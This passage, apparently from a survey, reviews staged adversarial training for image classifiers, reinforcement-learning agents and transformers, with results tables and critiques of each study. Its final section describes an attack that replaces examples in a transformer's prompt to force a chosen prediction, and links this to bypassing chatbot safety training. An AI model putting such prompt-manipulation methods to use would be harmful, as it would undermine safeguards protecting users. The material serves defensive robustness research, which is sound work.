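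The second stage raised robust accuracy by 13.2 points. Training with the weak attack still gave 11.3 of those points, so most of the gain came from the larger images and the extra training. Moving from PGD(1) to PGD(3) added the other 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by two points.

Wang and colleagues also report that using the second stage's computation to extend the first stage instead gave much worse results. Image size could explain that too, because the longer run would still have used only small images. They did not try the strong attack before the weak one.

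Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, but the 39.3% in the last row shows that this had not happened by the end of the first stage.

### Where the record came from

The largest AdvXL model, ViT-g/14, reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The previous best robust accuracy was 59.6%, from a model trained with about a twelfth of the computation. Although the AdvXL model was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, it also scored 70.4% against ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes to the image. Both scores were about 13 to 14 points above the previous best.

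Most of this improvement came from bigger models and more data:

| Model | Data for the first stage | Images processed in the first stage | Clean | PGD(20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | Larger version of ImageNet | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 400 million web images | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
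| ViT-H/14 | About a billion web images | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Because web images have captions instead of class labels, the network in that version of the first stage learned to match each attacked image to its caption, as encoded by a frozen CLIP text model. The second stage used ImageNet's labels, so the objective changed along with the attack and the image size.

At ordinary scale, the staged ViT-B/16 was less accurate than an earlier ViT-B/16 trained at full resolution throughout with about five times the computation. The earlier model had 76.6% clean accuracy and 53.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The staged model had 73.0% and 52.5%, and its robust accuracy was measured with PGD, a weaker attack. Staging contributed to the record by reducing computation enough to make training on billions of images practical.

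Wang and colleagues ranked large ImageNet models in 2024 using the *RobustBench* test procedure. Two AdvXL models led, followed by a Swin-L trained at one resolution with one attack strength, then a ConvNeXt that started from clean pretrained weights. Staging was common among the leaders at that time, but a model could rank just below AdvXL without it.

### Starting from clean weights instead

The ConvNeXt came from Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. Their first stage was ordinary training on clean ImageNet images, often already done by someone else, since public libraries offer such weights. They then trained adversarially on the same dataset for 50 epochs at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

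| Network | Random starting weights | Clean pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0% / 37.1% | 69.4% / 41.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5% / 31.7% | 68.0% / 38.9% |
| ViT-S | 61.5% / 31.8% | 66.8% / 39.1% |
| ViT-S with a convolutional stem | 62.8% / 34.4% | 71.2% / 44.3% |

A convolutional stem uses several small convolutions in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. Starting from clean weights raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points, far more than two-stage training has achieved on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The data did not change, and weights pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet brought no further benefit. But the pretrained networks trained for many more epochs in total, and 50 adversarial epochs may be too few for a network that starts from random weights.

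Longer runs suggest that this explains much of the gain. Wang and colleagues report 55.8% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ConvNeXt-B trained on 384 million images without pretrained weights. Singh and colleagues started from clean weights and reached 56.3% with 320 million images, though their version also had a convolutional stem. For the larger ConvNeXt-L, Singh and colleagues reached 57.7% from clean weights with 128 million adversarial images, compared with 58.5% for Wang and colleagues' network with 384 million. Starting from clean weights therefore seems mainly to reduce how much adversarial training a network needs.

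Starting from weights trained on clean images can make heavy data augmentation usable. Singh and colleagues found that a ConvNeXt failed to train with it when starting from random weights. When training started from clean weights, the same augmentation added 4.9 points of robust accuracy for ConvNeXt-T, though only 0.1 for ViT-S.

These networks withstood a sudden switch to adversarial training, unlike the non-robust Swin on car models. This may be because the learning rate restarted at a low value and ImageNet has far more images per class.

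Training on clean images in the first stage would take half as much computation per image as AdvXL's single-step adversarial training, but Wang and colleagues did not test this, so we can't tell from their results which makes better use of computation.

### Reusing a robust encoder in a multimodal model

UCSC-VLAA, the group behind AdvXL, released the weights of its two largest models with the code for *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) reused AdvXL encoders in models that caption images and answer questions about them. In these models, a projection layer converts the image encoder's features into a form that a language model can process.

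The first test was how well a linear map could match each encoder's features to those of CLIP, the usual encoder. With this map, the AdvXL encoders recognised new classes under attack much better than encoders made robust on ImageNet alone.

Malik and colleagues then trained full multimodal models with the AdvXL encoders. Under strong attacks, these models beat those using earlier robust versions of CLIP by an average of 28 points on CIDEr, which scores captions by their similarity to human ones, and by 11.7 points in question-answering accuracy. Malik and colleagues attribute the gains to adversarial pretraining on images and text together, rather than to size alone. That is plausible, but the AdvXL encoders were also larger and were trained on far more images than the ImageNet-only encoders.

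They also tried adversarial training on the whole captioning and question-answering task. This added 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 points of question-answering accuracy with an AdvXL encoder, but worsened both clean and adversarial performance with a standard CLIP encoder. They concluded that a robust encoder is "a strict prerequisite".

That conclusion may be too strong. The training updated the projection layer and the language model but apparently not the encoder, so it could not directly repair fragile image features. The objective also used a fixed budget, and non-robust backbones in image classification did much better when the budget grew during training.

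### Extending robustness to other norms

A model that resists one type of attack can have no defense against another. For example, robustness to many small pixel changes may not protect against a few large ones. On CIFAR-10, a full ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 changes each of the 3,072 pixel values by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total change of about 96. An ℓ1 attack with the usual budget of 12 can make only an eighth of that total change, but it could change 12 values all the way from 0 to 1.

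Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, started with a ResNet-18 that resisted ℓ∞ attacks and fine-tuned it for three epochs. The "all three" column counts an image only if the network withstands the attacks in every norm:

| Fine-tuning method | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
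| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| One random norm per batch | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| All three norms, keeping the worst attack | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ only (E-AT) | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

About eight minutes of training with E-AT, the paper's own method, raised robustness to ℓ1 attacks by 41 points and lowered robustness to ℓ∞ attacks by 3.8. Robustness to ℓ2 attacks rose by eight points, although the training did not include them.

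A linear classifier shows why ℓ2 attacks can be left out. With weights w, the most that each attacker can lower the score is:

- ℓ∞: ε∞ Σ|w_i|
- ℓ1: ε₁ max|w_i|
- ℓ2: ε₂ √(Σw_i²)

Since Σw_i² is never more than max|w_i| × Σ|w_i|, a linear classifier with weights w_i that withstands the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks also withstands any ℓ2 attack with a budget up to √(ε∞ε₁). Here that budget is √(0.0314 × 12) = 0.61, above the 0.5 used in the test. Croce and Hein rely on a slightly sharper version of this result and conjecture that it holds approximately for neural networks, which is consistent with the ℓ2 column.

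All these methods keep training on ℓ∞ attacks while adding the others, which is probably why the earlier robustness mostly survived. Three epochs also leave little time for forgetting.

### Adding attacks one at a time

A developer may learn of a new attack only after deploying a model. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 with a sequence of four attacks: ℓ2, StAdv (which shifts pixels slightly), ℓ∞ and Recolor (which changes colours). They trained a network against ℓ2 attacks for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs each time they introduced a new attack.

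Fine-tuning on the new attack alone removed much of the earlier robustness. After the StAdv stage, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. The ℓ∞ stage restored it to 70.5% but cut accuracy under StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%. How much robustness a network loses therefore depends on how similar the attacks are, whereas CAT's network lost robustness to weaker versions of the same attack.

Dai and colleagues tried to limit the loss with a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's output scores:

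λ · max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

Here h(x) is the list of scores for the clean image x, and x′ is any altered version that the current attack allows. If the clean scores are (3, 1) and the attack can move them to (2, 2), the distance is √2, or about 1.41. TRADES uses a similar penalty but compares probabilities instead of scores.

Their theorem supports the penalty by comparing one network's losses under two attacks:

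L₁(h) − L₂(h) ≤ M · average(d₁ + d₂) + sampling error

L₁ is the larger loss, d₁ and d₂ are the furthest each attack can move the scores for an image, and M is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the scores. If neither attack can move the scores far, both losses must be close to the clean loss, so they must also be close to each other.

The theorem doesn't directly limit forgetting, because it compares two attacks on the same weights, and forgetting happens when the weights change. When fine-tuning uses only the new attack, the penalty covers only that attack, so the distance for the old attack can grow.

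Replay, meaning continued training on earlier attacks, addresses that gap. Dai and colleagues adapted Croce and Hein's way of choosing one attack per batch, which favours the attacks that currently do the most damage. If two attacks have average losses of 1 and 3, they get a quarter and three quarters of the batches. These are the results after the fourth attack:

| Fine-tuning method | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Recolor | All four |
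|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |
| New attack only, with penalty | 90.45% | 61.58% | 25.77% | 27.43% | 69.26% | 19.20% |
| Replay | 86.64% | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 68.05% | 29.44% |
| Replay, with penalty | 87.62% | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% |
| Every attack on each image, keeping the worst | 83.64% | 66.21% | 57.53% | 37.77% | 69.32% | 36.02% |

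Replay alone raised accuracy under all four attacks by 27 points, the penalty alone by 17, and the two together by 32, so each still helps when the other is present. The last method did slightly better without any penalty, but its final stage took 8.45 hours, compared with 3.35 for replay with the penalty.

Part of the penalty's benefit came from the first stage. Before any training on StAdv, a network trained on ℓ2 attacks had 2.08% accuracy under StAdv without the penalty and 48.23% with it. In a separate experiment on Imagenette, Dai and colleagues used the penalty only during fine-tuning, across 144 pairs of old and new attacks. It usually improved accuracy under both attacks, by as much as 8.7 points. A penalty based on random noise, which takes less compute, helped in initial training but often did harm in fine-tuning.

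Dai and colleagues also trained networks on all four attacks from the start, which gives a useful check on the value of the sequence:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | All four attacks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.32% | 30.76% | 13.15 |
| From scratch, every attack, keeping the worst | 84.30% | 37.44% | 61.09 |
| In sequence, with replay | 86.64% | 29.44% | 15.69 |
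| In sequence, with replay and penalty | 87.62% | 34.92% | 26.86 |

Without the penalty, learning the attacks in sequence was no better than mixing them from the start. There is no evidence here that the order helped, although the sampling rules differ slightly and the hours for training from scratch count only the epochs up to the best one. The penalty helped but doubled the length of the initial training. On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, training from scratch beat learning in sequence even with the penalty added to the sequence.

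The reasons for training in sequence are therefore practical. Nobody can train on an attack before it exists, and an update with replay took two to four hours.

### From broad classes to individual species

The last kind of staging changes the labels. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, trained a network to recognise 1,010 species of plants, animals and other organisms by working down the biological tree. Their method, the Curriculum for Hierarchical Adversarial Training (CHAT), used adversarial training at every level:

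| Level | Number of labels | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | 3 | 2% |
| Phylum | 4 | 2% |
| Class | 9 | 2% |
| Order | 34 | 9% |
| Family | 57 | 10% |
| Genus | 72 | 10% |
| Species | 1,010 | 65% |

The final layer has one row of weights and one bias for each label. When training moves down a level, CHAT builds a larger final layer and gives every new label a copy of its parent's row and bias. All the species in a genus therefore begin with the same score, and the model only has to learn what separates them. The backbone carries over and continues to train.

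Copying preserves which group has the highest-scoring label but can change the groups' total probabilities. Suppose two genera have scores of 2 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the first genus has one species and the second has four, the species probabilities add up to 40% and 60%. Subtracting the logarithm of the number of children from each copied bias would prevent this shift. CHAT copies the biases unchanged, so early training in each stage has to correct the shift.

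Jeanneret and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 with standard ImageNet pretraining. To save computation, they used free adversarial training, which uses each gradient calculation to update both the weights and the perturbation. They also measured the severity of errors by how far up the tree one must go to find a common ancestor of the predicted and correct species. Confusing two species of the same genus scores 1, and larger numbers mean worse mistakes. With the best settings found for each method, the results on validation images were:

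| Budget | Clean, plain | Clean, CHAT | PGD(50), plain | PGD(50), CHAT | Severity under PGD(50), plain | Severity under PGD(50), CHAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.40% | 32.84% | 12.33% | 13.36% | 3.20 | 3.06 |
| 6/255 | 24.87% | 27.19% | 7.13% | 8.32% | 3.44 | 3.29 |
| 8/255 | 19.65% | 23.29% | 4.31% | 6.07% | 3.71 | 3.49 |

CHAT improved every measure, raising robust accuracy by one to two points. Adding CHAT to TRADES raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 11.06% to 13.20%. Jeanneret and colleagues also ran a version of AutoAttack designed to push the prediction into a different branch of the tree, and CHAT still led by one to two points. That version doesn't test for confusions within a branch, so it doesn't replace the ordinary AutoAttack.

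A further experiment at 4/255 used the same attack settings for every method:

| Training method | Clean | PGD(50) |
|---|---|---|
| Species labels throughout | 29.64% | 11.07% |
| Coarse to fine, new random final layer at each level | 34.02% | 11.90% |
| Coarse to fine, copied final layer (CHAT) | 34.11% | 12.15% |
| CHAT with evenly spaced levels | 26.39% | 10.52% |

Copying the final layer added only 0.25 points of robust accuracy, so most of the benefit came through the backbone. The length of the species stage mattered more. Evenly spaced levels would give that stage about a seventh of training instead of 65%, and a network trained that way did worse than one trained on species throughout.

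The gain in robust accuracy is also no larger than the effect of tuning. Plain training scored 11.07% here but 12.33% with its best settings, slightly above CHAT's 12.15%. The earlier comparison used the best settings for both methods, so its estimate of CHAT's lead, about one point for this budget, is more reliable.

*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) trains separate networks for the levels of a label hierarchy instead of growing one classifier. One network chooses the broad class, each broad class has its own network for choosing the finer label, and the method multiplies their probabilities. This design can concentrate robustness on the broad decision, where errors are most serious.

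Jeanneret and colleagues attribute CHAT's gains to a feature space in which related species lie close together. Training on all levels of the tree at once might produce the same arrangement, since it would give the network the same information about which species are related. A second control could group species at random, which would keep the growing number of labels but remove their biological meaning. The published comparisons include neither control, so they are stronger evidence for using the hierarchy than for introducing its levels in order.

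## Staged robust training in reinforcement learning and language models

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a game, instead of correct labels. It takes a long series of actions, each of which affects what it observes next, whereas an image classifier gives one answer per image. An adversarial example for an agent is an observation changed slightly, within the perturbation budget, that leads the agent to take a bad action.

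In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) trained agents to play Atari games while raising the perturbation budget in stages. They illustrated the threat with a game image that normally makes the agent move up but makes it move down after a small perturbation.

### Attacks on an agent

The Atari agents are deep Q-networks (DQNs). For each possible action, the network estimates the total reward the agent can still collect if it takes that action, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

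A common attack lowers the probability of the best action, but this may only push the agent to an action that is almost as good. Wu and Vorobeychik instead trained against perturbations δ chosen to minimize

Σ over a of p(a | s + δ) · Q(s, a)

Here p(a | s + δ) is the probability of action a when the agent sees the altered observation, and Q(s, a) is a second network's estimate of that action's value in the true situation s. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9.8 and −5. One perturbation changes their probabilities to 0.1, 0.9 and 0, and another to 0.1, 0 and 0.9. The common attack scores both perturbations equally because each leaves the best action with probability 0.1. The sum above is 9.82 for the first and −3.5 for the second, so Wu and Vorobeychik's attack would choose the second.

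Full-strength attacks at the start could do more harm in reinforcement learning than in image classification. A classifier has the correct label for every attacked image, but an agent must discover through play which actions earn rewards. If attacks on its observations keep turning its good moves into bad ones, it may rarely receive a reward. The attack also relies on value estimates, which mean little in an untrained network. This argument is plausible, but the Atari experiments don't test it, because the agents had already learned to play before adversarial training began.

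### Keeping the best run and skipping levels

Wu and Vorobeychik's method, bootstrapped opportunistic curriculum learning (BCL), divides the budget into levels 1/255 apart. At each level it works as follows:

1. Train the best agent so far up to K separate times, for 4.5 million game frames each.
2. Give each resulting agent a score, which is its reward without attacks plus its average reward under attack at the current and previous budgets.
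3. Keep the agent with the highest score.
4. Test it at larger budgets, and continue training at the first budget it cannot yet withstand.

The conservative version always completes K runs and visits every level. The skipping version can move on after a good run and jump over levels the agent already withstands. If an agent trained at 6/255 also meets the required reward at 7/255 and 8/255, its next level is 9/255.

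Keeping the best of several runs matters because one failed run can spoil all the later levels. If each run had an independent 90% chance of success, training with one run per level would succeed at all 22 levels only 10% of the time. With three runs per level, the chance of at least one success at every level would be 98%.

The table gives average rewards over 20 games. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and the other games use different scales. The constant-budget column shows the best result from several training budgets, while the simple ramp uses one run per level.

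| Game and test budget | Constant budget | Simple ramp | BCL, conservative | BCL, skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 10/255 | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, 25/255 | −19.4 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
| Freeway, 10/255 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 28.8 | 31.1 |
| Freeway, 20/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 20.8 |
| BankHeist, 5/255 | 129.0 | 245.0 | 1,143.5 | 1,095.5 |
| BankHeist, 15/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 250.5 | 586.5 |
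| RoadRunner, 5/255 | 20,160 | 37,745 | 31,305 | 40,060 |
| RoadRunner, 15/255 | 0 | 0 | 6,335 | 1,195 |

At the largest budgets, BCL agents still scored points, while the others almost completely failed. The simple ramp did worse than its reported results suggest, because its final agents were so poor that Wu and Vorobeychik reported the best agent from any level instead.

### What made the difference?

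The BCL agents had an advantage because they started from RADIAL-DQN, an agent that already withstood perturbations of 3/255. Most of the constant-budget and simple-ramp agents in the table started from an ordinary DQN.

They also trained for longer, because Wu and Vorobeychik gave every method the same number of frames per run but not the same number of runs. Conservative BCL needed 66 runs in Pong, which is consistent with three runs at each of 22 levels. That amounts to 297 million frames, compared with 4.5 million for training at a constant budget. The skipping version averaged 19.3 runs in Pong, fewer than the 25 levels of the simple ramp, so extra computation doesn't explain its lead over the ramp in that game.

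A second set of experiments isolates the effect of keeping good runs. RADIAL-DQN trains on interval bounds, like the certified image classifiers described earlier, and Wu and Vorobeychik continued this training while raising the budget. One version had a single run per level. The other repeated a run up to three times if the agent's reward without attacks fell too low. Both started from the same robust agent and followed the same levels. These are the rewards at 10/255:

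| Game | RADIAL-DQN | Ramp, one run per level | Ramp, up to three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21.0 | −20.6 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 17.1 | 9.7 | 33.4 |
| BankHeist | 0.0 | 59.5 | 1,223.5 |
| RoadRunner | 495 | 37,865 | 37,865 |

In three of the games, the ramp worked well only with repeated runs. In RoadRunner, one run per level was enough, so the ramps with and without repeated runs have the same result. Much of BCL's advantage therefore seems to come from discarding failed runs. To measure what the rising budget adds, an experiment would have to start from RADIAL-DQN, train repeatedly at the full budget and keep the best agent each time.

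The skipping version also did about as well as or better than the conservative one in most cases. Wu and Vorobeychik suggest that skipping may prevent overfitting to small perturbations. Training at every level is evidently unnecessary, although the skips covered only one or two levels at a time.

Switching from interval bounds to adversarial examples partway through the curriculum gave the best results at 15/255 in two games. In BankHeist, the reward was 961.5, compared with 586.5 for the better of the two BCL versions that used only adversarial examples. In RoadRunner, it was 25,325, about four times the best result from either kind of training alone. After the switch, the RoadRunner agent needed one-thousandth of the usual learning rate to keep its reward without attacks from falling sharply.

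Some agents trained on interval bounds showed signs of gradient masking, so Wu and Vorobeychik ran four attacks on each agent, including one with 1,000 random starting points, and reported the lowest reward. But their PGD(30) attack used a step size of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is larger than even the 25/255 budget (0.098). Steps this large prevent fine adjustments, so the near-perfect Pong scores should be checked with smaller steps.

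Wu and Vorobeychik also tested two newer games with PPO, a learning algorithm that directly adjusts how the agent chooses actions. Training was stable enough that one run per level sufficed. In one game, FruitBot, training at a constant budget also greatly improved robustness up to 20/255. The need for repeated runs, and perhaps for a rising budget, may therefore depend on how unstable the learning algorithm is.

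### Drones with false position signals

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), Panda, Perrusquía and Guo trained a simulated drone to reach a destination while avoiding moving obstacles. They wanted it to cope with spoofing, in which an attacker sends false satellite signals that make the drone misjudge its position.

Their curriculum also begins with a robust agent, trained while an adversary controlled a tenth of each action. They then attacked its observations with PGD, raising the budget from 2.0 to 5.0 over 13 stages in steps of 0.25. These budgets apply to the drone's own observations and are not comparable with pixel budgets.

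To limit forgetting, Panda and colleagues penalized changes in the errors of the critic, the network that estimates future reward. Its temporal-difference (TD) error compares an estimate with what happens one step later:

TD error = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose the critic estimates a value of 10, the drone receives a reward r of 1, and the critic then values the next situation at 8. If the discount γ is 0.9, the TD error is 1 + 7.2 − 10 = −1.8.

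At each stage, training keeps the distribution of these errors close to that of the previous stage. To measure the distance between the two distributions, the program squares and rescales the errors, sorts the values from each stage, and averages the differences between matching positions. If the sorted values were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 before and are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5 now, the distance is (0.1 + 0 + 0.6)/3 = 0.23.

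This limits the value function only indirectly. The sorted errors could stay the same even if the critic went from being accurate near obstacles and inaccurate in safe situations to the reverse. The critic's training during these stages also omits the usual loss for predicting rewards.

With a constant position error, the adapted drone reached its destination within 500 steps in about 99% to 100% of missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best robust alternative. An ordinary agent did better than several of the robust ones but much worse than the adapted one. These figures don't measure whether the drones avoided collisions. In a second attack, the false position made obstacles seem farther away than they were. Most agents still arrived, but the adapted one's median step count was up to 22% lower than that of the best robust alternative.

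Panda and colleagues describe the spoofing attacks as unseen because the curriculum used only PGD. However, they compared agents trained at budgets of 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 under a spoofing attack and chose the 4.0 agent, so spoofing influenced the choice. The three agents averaged similar numbers of conflicts with obstacles, and the chosen one was the most consistent.

They also compared budget increases of 0.25, 1.0 and 2.0, and the smallest gave the highest rewards. But between 2.0 and 5.0, these increases produce 13, 4 and 2 stages, so if every stage lasts equally long, the smallest increase also gives the longest training. An equal amount of training at a constant budget of 4.0 would help show whether the gradual increase matters.

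### The conditions behind the drone guarantee

Panda and colleagues also derived a limit on how much a new attack can change the drone's expected reward:

|R_new − R_last| ≤ C·δ + complexity term + sampling error

R_new is the expected reward under the new attack, and R_last is the average reward measured at the last curriculum stage. δ is the distance between the distributions of TD errors under the two kinds of attack. C depends on the problem, and the complexity term grows with the range of behaviours the agent could have learned. The guarantee assumes that:

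- Stronger perturbations in the curriculum do not raise the expected reward.
- Small changes in the observation cause only limited changes in the reward and the critic's estimates.
- Similar distributions of TD errors imply similar distributions of what the drone observes next.

The proof presents the last condition as a consequence of smoothness, but smoothness ensures only the converse, that similar observations produce similar errors. Very different observations can also produce the same error. For example, if two attacks sent the drone to opposite sides of an obstacle but both gave the critic a TD error of 0.5, δ would be zero even though the outcomes differed. The guarantee therefore holds only if the TD errors reliably distinguish such cases, which is a demanding requirement.

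Panda and colleagues checked smoothness by measuring how quickly the reward, the drone's movement and the critic's estimates changed between neighbouring situations. They measured these only without perturbations and at a budget of 0.25, far below the curriculum's starting point of 2.0, so the results are weak evidence for smoothness where the guarantee depends on it.

### Transformers that learn from examples in a prompt

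Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) uses a numerical task. Each prompt contained 40 pairs of an input x, made up of 20 numbers, and an output y. The outputs followed a hidden linear rule, and the transformer had to predict y for one more input.

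An attacker could replace some of the pairs to force a particular prediction. The new values could be any size, so the number of replaced pairs served as the perturbation budget.

A simplified version of the linear transformer they studied shows how one pair can be enough. For M examples, it predicts

ŷ = (1/M) Σ y_i (x_i · x_query)

If there are 40 examples and x_i · x_query is 4 for one of them, raising that example's output by 50 raises the prediction by 50 × 4/40 = 5. Since the attacker can choose any output, they can produce any prediction. Anwar and colleagues proved that a trained single-layer linear transformer has this weakness. They also successfully attacked larger transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model.

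They then compared two ways of making an eight-layer transformer robust. Adversarial pretraining used attacked prompts for all 500,000 updates. Adversarial fine-tuning used clean prompts for 500,000 updates, then attacked prompts for another 100,000. The two methods gave nearly the same robustness.

The staged version needed much less computation. Each attack took five gradient steps, so an adversarial update took about six times as much computation as a clean one. Pretraining therefore took the equivalent of 3 million clean updates, and the staged version took 1.1 million. As with the image classifiers that started on clean images, staging saved computation without making the final model clearly more robust.

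Training against attacks on the x of a single pair improved robustness even when the attacker changed the x in seven or more pairs. Training with three altered pairs worked better against attacks on the outputs than training with one. Accuracy on clean prompts fell moderately after training against attacks on the outputs, but very little after training against attacks on the inputs.

One possible explanation is that the transformer learned to ignore examples that don't fit the others. Anwar and colleagues attribute the linear transformer's weakness to its inability to do this. A rule for ignoring one outlier might also work for several, as long as enough clean examples remain.

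The main robustness measure compares the prediction with the attacker's target, not the correct answer, so an attack that misses its target can still leave the prediction wrong. If the correct answer is 2, the target is 10 and the transformer predicts −5, the attack has missed its target by 15, but the prediction is wrong by 7. Anwar and colleagues define a separate measure of the error from the correct answer.

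These results are only indirect evidence about language models that handle text. Anwar and colleagues caution that linear regression is a simple task. Their attacker also needs one specific output, whereas someone trying to bypass a chatbot's safety training may accept any unsafe answer. Robustness against the first attacker may therefore not extend to the second.

The experiment also kept the number of altered pairs constant during each adversarial stage, so it tested training on clean prompts before attacked ones, but not training on weak attacks before strong ones. A test of the second ordering could raise the number of altered pairs from one to three to seven during training and compare the result with training on the same attacks in shuffled order.
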